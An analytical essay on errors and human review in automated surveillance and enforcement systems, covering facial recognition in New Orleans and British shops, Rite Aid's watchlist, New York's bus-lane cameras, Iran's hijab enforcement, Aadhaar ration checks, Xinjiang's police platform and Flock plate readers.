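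From early 2023, however, officers also received alerts from Project NOLA, a non-profit that runs a large network of crime cameras on private property. About 200 of the cameras had live facial recognition. When one of them matched a passer-by with someone on the group's watchlist, an app sent an alert to officers' phones. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May 2025 and linked it to at least 34 arrests.

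The ordinance had sensibly assigned the check to an examiner at a desk, who can take several minutes to compare two photographs without worrying that the suspect will walk off. The alerts moved the decision to an officer on patrol, who had to find the person and compare their face with a picture on a phone. Even passport officers regularly get that kind of comparison wrong with the person standing in front of them.

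Judging how well the officers did would require more than the count of 34 arrests. It would also require the number of alerts, the number of people stopped and the number who turned out to be somebody else. London's police publish most of these figures for every deployment, which is how outsiders could check their claims, but New Orleans has no comparable log.

Anne Kirkpatrick, the city's police superintendent, paused the automatic alerts in April 2025 while her department reviewed whether they complied with the ordinance. She has also argued for the technology and says police can use it without surveilling the public. Bryan Lagarde, the former police officer who founded Project NOLA, presents the network as a way for residents and businesses to help catch dangerous people.

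Their best example came in May 2025, when ten men escaped from the city's jail. Project NOLA's cameras picked out two of them in the French Quarter soon after the state police sent the list, and officers caught one nearby. Kirkpatrick cited the case as a reason facial recognition was so important.

It is a good example, partly because the watchlist had only ten names. If a system makes one false match per 60 million comparisons, checking a million passers-by against ten names has about a one in six chance of producing a false alert. Checking them against a standing list of 10,000 names would produce about 170 false alerts. The jail also had recent, clear photographs, and everyone on the list was wanted. An ordinance could allow live searches in an emergency like that without allowing a permanent list.

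A proposal to authorise live alerts more broadly went to the city council in 2025 and stalled, but the cameras remained. In August 2026, Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* still described everyone in New Orleans as being watched with facial recognition cameras. The magazine is critical of this surveillance, but its description is compatible with the pause, because Kirkpatrick could stop alerts to her officers but the cameras belong to other people.

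### Nine hundred alerts for one face

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to check customers against a private watchlist of people it suspected of shoplifting and other offences. In a December 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that the system had generated thousands of false matches. Staff who acted on them followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

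Rite Aid had put tens of thousands of people on its facial recognition watchlist, many from poor photographs, and according to the FTC it had not tested the system's accuracy. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, but it accepted an order banning it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

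According to a statement by Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, one entry on the watchlist produced more than 900 alerts within five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. No one person could have made all those visits, so anyone reviewing the alerts together could have spotted the error and deleted the entry on the first day.

But the decision was left to a shop assistant who saw only one store's alerts, about seven over the five days, and it is quite believable that a local thief would visit seven times. Better-trained assistants would have caught some of these mistakes by comparing the faces, but the most obvious evidence was at head office, where apparently nobody was checking.

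### Four seconds in a British shop

Facewatch, a British company, runs live facial recognition for more than 125 retailers with thousands of shops, including Sainsbury's, Home Bargains and Sports Direct. It sent them a record 55,462 alerts in May 2026 (Salivio, 2026, *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts*). London's police, who run the country's best-known police system, produced 2,878 alerts in the first nine and a half months of the year, about as many as Facewatch sends shop staff in two days.

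Facewatch says it uses two algorithms followed by a human check, and claims 99.98% accuracy before an alert goes to a shop. If that means 0.02% of alerts are wrong, about 11 were false in May, and the false alert rate was roughly one twenty-fourth of London's in 2024–25.

The figure is the company's own, and it is unclear how the company would learn about its mistakes. A police officer who stops the wrong man usually finds out when he checks the man's identity, but a shop assistant who asks somebody to leave has no right to see identification, and the customer may go without ever learning why.

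The figure also doesn't cover mistakes in the watchlist. The BBC reported that staff at two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester asked Danielle Horan to leave in 2025. She was on the watchlist because somebody had wrongly accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll that she had paid for. The system had recognised her correctly, so comparing the faces again would not have revealed the mistake.

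Sharing between stores makes that kind of error harder to catch. Nick Fisher, Facewatch's chief executive, says more than half of all alerts come from incidents in other stores. He offers this as a reason for retailers to join the network, and it is a good one for catching people who steal from several shops. But it also means that the shop assistant who gets the alert usually didn't see what happened and can't say whether the accusation was fair.

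In July 2026 the company announced a new platform, due that autumn, that will also alert the police when the system matches someone it categorises as a serious offender entering a shop. Salivio reports that this will take "an average of four seconds". The company's statements don't make clear whether the human check happens within those four seconds. Fisher says the warning comes within four seconds of "the moment the worst offenders are matched and flagged", which could mean either when the software finds a match or when a person approves it.

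The figure's history suggests the first. Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* (2026) compares the four seconds with an average of nine that Facewatch reported in January. If both figures measure the whole process, the company has cut five seconds from a procedure that includes a human reviewer. Because sending the images and the alert also takes time, the reviewer would have less than four seconds on average to compare two faces. That is not much more than the two seconds at which forensic examiners lost their advantage over students.

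If the four seconds are counted from the end of the human check, they measure only how long the alert takes to arrive, and the reviewer may have plenty of time. The figure would then be harmless, but it would not be the time between a person walking in and the police receiving the alert. Police alerts may also skip the human check altogether, though nothing Facewatch has announced suggests this. The company could clear this up by publishing how long its reviewers spend on each match.

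Charlie Whelton of Liberty, a civil-liberties group, called the technology "untested" and "opaque", and pointed out that it isn't illegal to enter a shop, even for someone previously caught shoplifting. An officer who responds to one of these alerts will therefore often meet someone who is only shopping. The officer will know that a company considers this person a serious offender, and will probably arrive expecting trouble. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, is concerned that the planned legal framework for police facial recognition leaves out private companies. However, there are also UK plans for a code on commercial use.

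### What a slower check would cost

Facewatch gains very little from those few seconds. A shopper normally stays for several minutes, and the police need time to arrive. If they take five minutes, a reviewer spending half a minute on the faces adds a tenth to the response time. An officer using Mobile Fortify has even less need to hurry, because he already has the person in front of him and a phone that can read fingerprints. Only the New Orleans alerts were really urgent, since somebody walking past a camera can be gone in a minute. Even there, a dispatcher could compare the pictures while officers were on their way.

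More time alone won't help reviewers if official policy already treats a match as definitive. Suppose a reviewer would normally reject half of all false matches. If her agency tells her that a match is definitive, she will reject almost none, even if she studies the two faces for an hour and sees that they differ. The same goes for better training and clearer photographs. DHS could fix this at less cost than any other problem in the chain, by restoring the rule that a match can't be the only basis for enforcement and telling officers what to do when a document contradicts the match.

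Private ownership is harder to deal with because the people who write rules for the police often have no power over the people who run the cameras. New Orleans required trained examiners, but for two years officers received matches from a group that the requirement didn't cover. In Britain, Facewatch compiles the watchlist, decides who counts as a serious offender, employs the reviewers and calculates their accuracy. It may do all of this well, but a police force that plans to send officers in response to its alerts should still ask what share of the software's matches the reviewers reject. If they reject almost none, either the software is very accurate or the reviewers are approving matches without checking them. The police could find out only by testing the reviewers with deliberate false matches.

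## What happens when the system imposes the penalty itself?

Drivers caught by New York's bus cameras learn of the accusation when the fine arrives in the post. A city employee is supposed to have looked at the pictures, but nobody has heard the driver's side, and the fine stands if the driver does nothing. In Iran, people can receive a text message threatening to impound their car moments after someone reports that a woman in it was bareheaded. In India, a fingerprint reader in a ration shop can block a family's subsidised food on the spot.

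### How a bus issues a parking ticket

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) had enforcement cameras on 76 bus routes by October 2026, according to MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement*. The cameras detect vehicles standing in bus lanes, blocking bus stops or double-parked. As the bus passes, the system photographs the vehicle's rear plate and records its position by GPS. Drivers may stop briefly to let somebody out, so a second bus must also record the same vehicle in the same place, more than five minutes later in a bus lane or two and a half minutes later elsewhere.

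The second sighting is good evidence that the car had not moved, but it adds no evidence that the car was parked illegally, because both buses rely on the same map of the kerb.

The camera contractor and city technicians then review the recordings. In 2022 and 2023 the bus cameras recorded about 500,000 events, of which 229,442 led to fines, according to the New York City Department of Transportation's *New York City Bus Lane Camera Enforcement* (2024). More than half were rejected, but many for reasons unrelated to whether the car was parked illegally, so the rejection rate alone doesn't show that the review is strict. The rejection categories in reports.jehiah.cz's *MTA Rejected Bus Camera Violations* include valid violations where the city can't trace the owner, exempt vehicles such as ambulances, and pictures that are too dark. No category is specifically for cars in legal spaces, though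 "Technical Issue/Other" may include some.

Fines start at $50 and rise in steps to $250 for repeat offenders. If the owner neither pays nor disputes a camera fine within about 77 days, the city enters a default judgment for the fine plus penalties and interest, according to the NYC Department of Finance's *Annual Report of New York City Parking Tickets and Camera Violations* (2025). The city can eventually clamp or tow the car.

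### The wrong map and the wrong date

In 2024 the MTA's AI bus cameras on two New York routes, the M79 and the Bx35, issued about 3,800 tickets by mistake. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reports that just over 870 of these went to legally parked vehicles. The M79 bus lane has gaps where parking is allowed, and nobody had programmed the system to exempt cars parked there. One driver, George Han, got three tickets in a day and about ten in all.

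The other 2,900 or so went to vehicles that may well have been in the way, but both routes were still in the 60-day period when drivers are supposed to get only warnings. A reviewer could not have spotted the system's timing error from the photographs, which would have shown a real violation.

The tickets for legally parked cars are harder to excuse. Another driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the picture on his summons showed him parked before the start of the bus lane. The city's transport department says a human reviews every camera ticket, but it would not tell NBC New York how many reviewers it has or how they missed hundreds of these errors. Its cameras of all kinds issue more than 40,000 tickets a day. At one minute per ticket, reviewing a day's tickets would take about 670 hours, or 83 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, not counting the events that reviewers reject.

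The MTA reversed all 3,800 tickets, refunded anyone who had paid and said it had fixed the software. A transit agency in Alameda, California, also issued $110 tickets to some legally parked cars, and it too said staff had reviewed the cases, according to the Rutgers Center for Urban Policy Research's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions*.

### Are the cameras worse than traffic wardens?

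Probably not. In the year to June 2025, New York's bus cameras issued 1.32 million tickets, and judges dismissed 14,305 of them, or 1.1%, after a hearing. The NYC Department of Finance also counts tickets that people wrote for much the same offences:

| Offence | Issued by | Tickets | Dismissed after a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double parking | Bus camera | 524,105 | 0.7% |
| Double parking | Person | 340,348 | 10.4% |
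| Bus stop | Bus camera | 565,001 | 1.4% |
| Bus stop | Person | 217,787 | 2.3% |
| Bus lane | Bus camera | 230,014 | 1.1% |
| Bus lane | Person | 34,213 | 3.6% |

This comparison makes the cameras look somewhat better than they are. A first camera ticket costs $50, while tickets written by hand or on a hand-held device usually cost $115, so their recipients have more reason to contest them. Commercial vehicles, whose owners often contest tickets in bulk, also received almost a third of the double-parking tickets that people wrote, but only 5% of those from cameras. Still, people make plenty of mistakes. Feuerherd (2026), in *As NYPD cracked down on quality-of-life violations*, reports that hearing officers dismissed 47% of the 98,000 civil tickets that New York police wrote in a year for things like public urination. Most of the dismissed tickets had defects in the paperwork, which police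 still fill in by hand.

The bus cameras' record looked worse in 2022 and 2023, when owners challenged 14% of tickets and won 41% of those challenges, overturning about 6% of all tickets. The software may have improved since then, or fewer owners may be challenging their tickets. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the number of challenges for each type of camera ticket, which the finance department doesn't publish.

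It is also unclear how many of the unchallenged tickets were wrong. A driver who knows he is innocent is much more likely to object, so the 41% can't apply to everyone. But if even 4% of the 203,000 unchallenged tickets from those two years were mistaken, that would be about 8,000 wrong fines on top of the 13,000 that judges dismissed.

### Faster buses, on most routes

The case for the cameras is that a parked car can delay a busload of people or force someone in a wheelchair to board from the middle of the road. Streetsblog NYC's *Go ACE! Bus Stops Are Clearer Than Ever* (2026) cites MTA figures showing 40% fewer drivers caught blocking bus stops on the camera routes and buses running 5% faster on average.

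On a three-mile trip at the current average of 8.3 miles per hour, a 5% increase in speed saves about a minute. If a million riders a day each saved a minute, they would save nearly 17,000 hours a day in total. That would be a large benefit to weigh against a few thousand refunded tickets, provided the cameras caused the increase.

The cameras probably account for only part of the improvement in bus speeds. In its report on the earlier bus-lane cameras, the transport department acknowledges that their effect is hard to separate from that of other improvements made at the same time. Manhattan's congestion charge, which began in January 2025, must also have helped some routes. Quigley (2026), in *The MTA bus routes that slowed down*, found that buses had become at least 2% slower on nine or more of the 67 camera routes. The Bx20 slowed the most, which the MTA blamed on bridge repairs. In Philadelphia,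 the median bus trip in camera areas was 41 seconds shorter in March 2026 than a year earlier. A transit planner there told the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the change was "not massive but it is appreciable".

Some New York drivers have also learned to hide their plates by draping a towel over them or leaving the boot open. The MTA classed 7% of its images as unreadable in 2024, 11% in 2025 and 17% in early 2026, though dirty lenses and bad weather account for some of these. Hidden plates don't explain most of the fall in blocked bus stops, because a drop in the readable share from 93% to 89% would cut tickets by only about 4%. Many drivers must have stopped parking there. But the trend means the fines increasingly fall on people who leave their plates uncovered.

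A covered plate can also lead to a fine for the wrong person. In 2023 a driver with the plate KUT2820 got a speeding ticket because the owner of KUT2828 had hidden the last digit. The ticketed driver won his appeal by sending in photographs of his own car, Streetsblog NYC (2023) reported.

### Text warnings and seized cars in Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her hijab, and mass protests followed. The UN Human Rights Council appointed a fact-finding mission, which published its final report in March 2025.

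The mission obtained Nazer, an Iranian police mobile app. Users enter the number plate of a vehicle in which a woman is not wearing a hijab, along with the place, date and time. The app then flags the vehicle to the police and texts its registered owner in real time. The message warns that the police will impound the vehicle if the owner ignores such warnings, according to passages of the report quoted by KEYT. *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent* reports that the police extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport in September 2024.

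AccessWDUN (2025) describes Nazer as open to the public, but Iran International and *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent* describe its users as vetted individuals and police officers. In either case, a person looks into a car and reports what they see. The app then automatically links the plate to the car's owner and sends the owner a threatening text. Because the text goes out in real time, it is unlikely that anyone checks the accusation first. The owner may be a husband, a taxi firm or a hospital, and the purpose may well be to give all of them a reason to police what their passengers wear.

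Iranian police use roadside cameras to penalize women who are unveiled in their cars. Amnesty International reported in July 2023 that, according to police figures, the police had sent almost a million warning texts to women filmed this way in about two months. They had also sent about 133,000 orders to stop using a vehicle for a set period and confiscated 2,000 cars. This doesn't require face recognition, because a camera can capture the license plate and a person or a simple classifier can judge whether a head is covered.

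The best evidence of face recognition comes from Amirkabir University in Tehran, where the mission found that the authorities had installed it at the entrance gate to find women without a hijab. The mission's finding about the main roads was weaker. In AccessWDUN's summary, cameras there "are believed to be involved" in the search for uncovered women. One member of the mission, Shaheen Sardar Ali, called the state's use of apps, drones and face recognition "very far-reaching and highly intrusive". Her description fits what the mission documented, but it doesn't show that Iran can recognise any bareheaded woman in the street and punish her automatically. Plate readers and informers are enough to explain most of the known text messages and seizures.

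Errors matter less in Iran than in New York. An innocent owner can lose his car over a false report, but a perfectly accurate system would punish more women under a law that the mission treats as part of a systematic persecution. President Masoud Pezeshkian suggested before his election in 2024 that enforcement might ease. Instead the authorities tightened it with new surveillance technology, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN warning on situation in Iran* (2025).

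### Refused rations in India

When poor families in India collect subsidised grain, the harmful error in the biometric check is a missed match, in which the machine fails to recognise someone who is who she claims to be. This is the reverse of the usual error, the false match, which harms innocent people when police search for a suspect.

The checks use Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number that the government has linked to the fingerprints, irises and faces of more than a billion people. At a ration shop, a customer puts a finger on a reader, and the system compares the print with the one stored under that customer's number. Age and manual work wear fingerprints down, so the people who most need the grain are often the hardest to recognise. The connection to the central database can also fail.

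In 2018 the head of the agency that runs Aadhaar told India's Supreme Court that 88% of authentications for government services succeeded. The finance ministry's *Economic Survey* for 2016–17 gave estimated failure rates ranging from 5% in one district of Andhra Pradesh to 37% in Rajasthan and 49% in Jharkhand. These rates count failed checks, and some people passed on a later try. If failures were random, a 12% failure rate would mean that only about one person in 600 failed three times in a row. But a labourer with worn fingertips may fail on every attempt, month after month.

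Guidance from 2017 told agencies not to refuse people because of a failed fingerprint. They could instead try an iris scan, a one-time code sent to a phone or another family member's finger. As a last resort, the shop could check a document and write the sale in a register. But the dealer keeps the register, and biometric checks exist largely because dealers used to record sales to customers who never came and then sell the grain elsewhere. Dealers can continue this fraud if the override is easy to use, but restricting it leaves genuine customers without food.

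The best measurement of both effects comes from Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar's *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), a randomised experiment in Jharkhand covering areas with 15 million beneficiaries. Requiring biometric authentication did not by itself reduce the amount of missing grain, and it made collection slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number received 10% less, so the fallbacks evidently didn't protect everybody, and much of the harm came from gaps in the records rather than unreadable fingerprints.

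The government's case became stronger later in the same study. Officials started using the transaction data to work out how much grain each dealer should still have had, and cut new deliveries accordingly. Theft fell sharply, but households also received less grain because dealers passed some of the loss on to them.

India's food ministry said in November 2024 that digitisation and Aadhaar checks had removed 58 million fake ration cards. This count of cancelled cards may overstate the fraud, because some cancelled cards belonged to real families. In September 2017, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, Santoshi Kumari, died after her family lost its ration card, reportedly because the card was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she had starved, and the state government blamed malaria.

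Pensioners face a similar test once a year, when they must prove they are still alive. Retired government staff can do so with a fingerprint, an iris scan or a face scan on a phone, which is much easier than going to the bank if it works. They can still hand in a paper certificate, so a failed scan is inconvenient but doesn't stop their income.

### When correction depends on an appeal

In November 2018, a traffic system in Ningbo, China, displayed a picture of Dong Mingzhu, a well-known businesswoman, on a public screen as a jaywalker. The camera had captured her face in an advertisement on a passing bus. The police deleted the record and promised to improve the system. It helped that Dong was famous and the mistake was obviously absurd. An unknown person mistaken for a jaywalker who looked like them would have had to notice the screen and then convince the police of the error.

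If no one properly checks a finding before the system imposes a penalty, the accused has to disprove it. The driver with the KUT2820 plate needed photographs of his car. An Indian labourer can't produce better fingerprints, and an Iranian car owner would have to show that a passenger's head was covered on a particular street at a particular minute.

Most people don't appeal, and this leaves most mistakes in place. If a system makes N decisions, a share e of them are wrong, and a share r of the people wronged get their decision overturned, then

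mistakes left uncorrected = N × e × (1 − r)

If a system makes 1 million decisions and 1% are wrong, it makes 10,000 mistakes. If 10% of the people wronged appeal successfully, appeals correct 1,000 of those mistakes, and the other 9,000 people pay a fine or go without a benefit. If a reviewer had caught half of the mistakes before the decisions went out, 4,500 would have remained after appeals.

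The agency will also overestimate its own accuracy. It sees 1,000 overturned decisions in a million, an error rate of 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%. If it made appeals harder, so that only 5% of the wronged succeeded, the apparent error rate would halve while the number of uncorrected mistakes rose from 9,000 to 9,500. New York's 1.1% dismissal rate is an unreliable measure of accuracy for the same reason.

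New York makes it fairly easy to contest a ticket. Almost two-thirds of hearings take place online or through a phone app, and a private driver who turns up in person gets a hearing the same day. Even so, fewer than 10% of the city's 16.5 million parking and camera tickets in the year to June 2025 had a hearing. An hour spent contesting a $50 ticket is often worth more to the driver than the fine.

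Companies with delivery fleets can give up their right to a hearing in exchange for reduced fines, which the city sets according to how often such companies win at hearings. The discount averaged 22% in the same year and is in effect an automatic refund for the tickets a judge would probably have thrown out. It doesn't apply to bus-camera fines, and private drivers get no such discount.

A successful appeal also corrects only one decision, while the fault that caused it may keep producing more. Gary Allette, a disabled Navy veteran in far western New York State, got a ticket in 2026 for a plate that belongs to a New York City bus. The city's hearing office dismissed it in June, but apparently nobody corrected the record that tied the plate to him. Between 10 August and 3 September the city issued him thirteen more tickets, each with a picture of the same bus, according to Post-Journal's *County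 resident given citations for license plate* (2026). City buses are supposed to be exempt, and any reviewer who glanced at the photograph should have seen that it showed one.

Some errors affect too many people to be corrected through individual appeals. The town of Hempstead, on Long Island, uses cameras on school buses to ticket drivers who pass a stopped bus. Newsday found that about 70,000 of the more than 270,000 tickets the town issued in 2023 and 2024, or 26%, came from three school districts that weren't taking part in the programme. A driver who had passed a bus could easily not think to ask whether the district had signed up. The town has since drastically cut its ticketing in those districts, but months after an official demanded refunds for any improper tickets, it had announced no plan to pay them. Newsday also reported that the county traffic court stopped hearing school-bus-camera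 cases for a time while Hempstead continued to issue tickets.

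## What changes when sensors and databases are linked?

Gary Allette's repeated tickets came from one wrong record in one city's files. A wrong record can do more damage when other agencies hold copies of it, because whoever made the mistake usually can't correct those copies.

Linking databases requires a common key, an identifier that appears in more than one of them, such as a number plate, a phone's serial number or a national identity number. Suppose a roadside camera records a plate. The vehicle registry lists that plate under a woman's name and identity number, and a court's list of people who missed a hearing includes the same identity number. Software can join the three records in a fraction of a second and send her likely location to the nearest patrol car.

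A face is a less reliable key because two pictures of it never match exactly. The software first finds the most similar face on file, then uses that person's name or number to look up everything else. If it matches a passer-by to person A with a score of 0.96, the next database receives A's identity number and returns A's address, car and relatives. Those records are exact and consistent, so an officer sees a convincing file with little sign that it may be about the wrong person. Mobile Fortify, an app used by US immigration officers, matches the face first and then looks up the records in this way.

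### One typing error, four police forces

In an invented example, a police clerk recording a stolen car's plate types a 3 instead of an 8. The mistyped plate belongs to a nurse who regularly drives through four police areas. The clerk's force notices the mistake after a day and corrects its watchlist, but three other forces have already copied the entry. One replaces its copy every week and another every month. The third added the plate to its own list, where entries stay for a year.

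If q is the chance that police in an area stop her on a given day while her plate is on their list, and d is the number of days it stays there, then

expected wrongful stops = the sum of q × d over all the areas

With q at one in 100 everywhere, the total is (1 + 7 + 30 + 365) / 100, or about four stops. More than three and a half of them come from the list that nobody refreshes. Correcting the original within an hour instead of a day would make almost no difference, while a weekly refresh of that last list would cut the total to 0.45. (This assumes that no officer who stops her gets the list fixed, which is pessimistic but not absurd.)

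Each stop can also create a new record. One force might log that it stopped the nurse on suspicion of car theft. That record is accurate, so correcting the watchlist won't remove it. An officer elsewhere who sees two earlier stops may become more suspicious of her, although both came from the same typing error.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

The most extreme documented case of linking is in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the authorities held up to a million of them in political indoctrination camps, and used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help choose whom to detain. Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the system, largely from police procurement notices.

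The group then obtained a copy of the phone app that officers used with the platform and had a Berlin security company reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the findings. The researchers had no password and never connected to the platform's servers. They could recreate many of the app's forms and read its instructions, but they couldn't examine the central software that produced the alerts.

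The platform tied its data to each person's identity number. It collected electricity readings, records of parcel deliveries, and sightings from checkpoints and from cameras, some with face recognition. Equipment at some checkpoints secretly recorded the identifying codes of people's phones. Officials who visited homes added details such as height, blood type and the colour of the family car.

From July 2016, drivers at petrol stations had to swipe an identity card to buy fuel, and a camera read the car's plate. If the buyer wasn't the registered owner, the platform sent an officer to find out why. The officer picked a reason from a menu, such as a borrowed or rented car, and recorded whether the case looked suspicious. Buying petrol and driving a friend's car are both ordinary, and the police would hardly have noticed the combination without linked records.

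Much of this needed little AI beyond face and license plate recognition. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to run on simple if-then rules, but could not tell how far the central system used anything more advanced.

The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who used an "abnormal" amount of electricity, had given up their smartphone or seldom used their front door. It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many services that hide what a user does online. Other alerts concerned relatives, so an officer might have to investigate somebody because a family member had opened a new phone account.

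A long list of weak signs flags many people. If each of the 36 categories wrongly included 1% of the population, independently of the others, about 30% of people would be wrongly included in at least one (1 − 0.99³⁶). The real categories overlap, which lowers the figure, but some must have covered far more than 1%.

When a checkpoint recognised somebody on the platform's list, the app gave officers instructions. Its code contained three: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

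### What officers did with the alerts

Officials still evaluated people before sending them to the camps, so a human check formally existed. The evidence suggests that it was sometimes worthless and sometimes humane. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, AP, 2025) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of 2017 and that most of them were detained. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the regional government, said officers were told that "computers cannot lie". Leaked emails also show engineers at a supplier rushing to fix a software bug so that hundreds of people wrongly marked as high-risk could be released.

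An official told Human Rights Watch (2020) that police and village officials at first detained anyone whom an evaluation labelled suspicious. Later, he and his colleagues had too many alerts to check and little enthusiasm left, so they asked leading questions. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in his fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that all was well. This perfunctory checking probably spared many people, but the official also said that quotas had led police to arrest people almost at random.

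Some checks only consulted the same system again. In 2018 the platform flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought it must be a mistake, according to Kang. Then he looked her up on the platform, found her name and, having learned nothing else new about her, told her she would end up in the camps.

A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture gives the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch traced one woman's case to four phone calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Another person was detained after losing an identity card that somebody else then used, because the platform wrongly linked the stranger's actions to the card's owner. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the list, but accused none of them of planning or supporting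 violence.

Release from detention didn't clear the other records. Alim, a man in the 2019 report, had spent several weeks in a police detention centre. He moved freely for a week after his release, then set off an alarm as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him that the list changed every day and that he should stay away from public places. Another man, Nur, said his relatives' identity cards had been setting off checkpoint machines ever since his detention. People had no formal way to see what the platform held about them or to have it corrected.

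The Xinjiang government told AP that it uses surveillance to prevent terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group. Most of the app's categories do not mention ethnicity or religion. But the Aksu list includes people detained for studying the Quran without permission or wearing a veil, and Kang reports that some officials deducted points from people's risk scores just because they were Uyghur.

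Officials soon found other uses for the data, including vetting people who applied for police jobs or poverty relief. According to a procurement document from January 2020, the platform's builder also supplied a system of the same name outside Xinjiang, in the city of Yinchuan. Yinchuan is the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims.

*The Uyghur Reader*, a digest from the Uyghur advocacy group UHRP, reports that UN experts say the mass camps have largely closed but coerced labour and surveillance continue. Authorities are still adding surveillance equipment. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found in regional government documents from 2024 and 2025 that signs of ethnic identity can trigger surveillance. A 2024 contract for a vocational school specified technology to track students' movements, meals and compliance with curfew in real time. These documents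 are good evidence of what officials have ordered, but weaker evidence of how well it works or whether the 2017 platform still runs in its original form.

### Plate readers in the United States

American police have linked far less data about each person, but over a much larger area. Flock Safety, the best-known supplier of plate readers, says more than 5,000 communities use its products. Its cameras photograph every passing car, and the system stores the plate, colour, make and model with the time and place.

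Police receive alerts about stolen or wanted cars and can also search past sightings, often in other agencies' data as well as their own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that agencies commonly search thousands of networks nationwide without any reason to think the car has left the region.

The searches can be very useful. In December 2025, after a gunman killed two students at Brown University in Rhode Island, a witness described a car, and Flock cameras helped police trace it to a rental company that had the suspect's name. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) acknowledges that police like plate readers because they help solve crimes. Single successes don't show how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the cameras, but detectives often need to know where a car has been.

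The alerts can be unreliable. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that an audit found Los Angeles police had improperly investigated 161 people in two months after plate readers flagged their cars as stolen. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gives the error rate as 32.3%. If both figures describe the same cases, the audit covered about 500 flags. In London, about one in 208 facial recognition alerts was false in 2024–25, even though matching a face should be much harder than matching a plate.

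A camera can misread a license plate, or read it correctly and match it to a list of stolen cars that still includes one the owner has recovered. Better cameras would fix only the misreadings. Some of these errors led to what American police call high-risk stops, in which officers usually draw their guns.

A wrong entry in one state can also lead to a traffic stop in another. Straight Arrow reported that police in Minnesota pulled over an editor at The Drive, a car website, because a California police department had flagged the vehicle he was test-driving as stolen. The Minnesota officers had no easy way to tell from the alert whether the California record was right.

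A search across linked cameras can show a car's movements. If it finds the same car near a house at 8:05, at a clinic at 8:40 and back near the house at 10:15, an officer knows roughly where the car went that morning. Records from a few such mornings could show where the driver lives and what she was doing. Flock Safety says its cameras "do not and cannot track vehicles" because each takes a picture at a single point in time, but that is true only of an individual camera.

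### What the search logs reveal

Flock's system records who searched, when and for what stated reason. EFF used public-records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Hundreds of these searches were related to protests. EFF also found that more than 80 agencies had used terms that stereotype Romani people, including slurs, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Delaware's state police ran nine searches in one month in connection with an animal-rights group.

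In 2025 a Texas officer searched license plate data for a woman and gave her abortion as the reason. Techdirt reported that the officer ran the search on behalf of the woman's boyfriend, who wanted her prosecuted.

Flock answers that reported misuse is a small fraction of all searches and that its logs make abuse easier to detect. Both points are fair. Even a thousand improper searches would be less than 0.01% of 12 million. But officers write the reasons in those logs themselves, and EFF found that many entered only "investigation." An officer looking up a former girlfriend is unlikely to record that. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate a misuse rate from the logs because improper searches can be recorded the same way as legitimate ones.

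In a 2026 analysis of millions of searches, EFF argued that police had moved beyond specific investigations because no judge had to approve a search. EFF campaigns for a warrant requirement, so its conclusion is expected, but the analysis used the agencies' own search logs.

Cities can also lose control of who searches their data. According to a Berkeley police oversight document that lists concerns about Flock (City of Berkeley, 2026), police in nearby Mountain View discovered that the company had turned on a "nationwide" setting without telling them, which opened their data to federal agencies, including the Air Force. Local police elsewhere have run searches on behalf of federal immigration agencies, so a city's data can be used for deportations even if the city forbids its own officers to help with them.

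### Cities that cancelled

Many cities have ended their contracts with Flock over these concerns, particularly about immigration enforcement. The ACLU counted more than 55 localities that did so in the year to July 2026 (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*). Cancellations then accelerated. Secure Justice, a group opposed to surveillance, counted 214 since 2021, including 165 in the first eight months of 2026, 90 of them in August (TechSpot, 2026, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*).

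Flock told TechSpot that new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. At that ratio, Secure Justice's count would imply some 1,650 new partnerships in eight months, a third of all the communities Flock says it serves. The two sides are probably counting different things, though such growth is possible. Flock did not publish the number of new customers.

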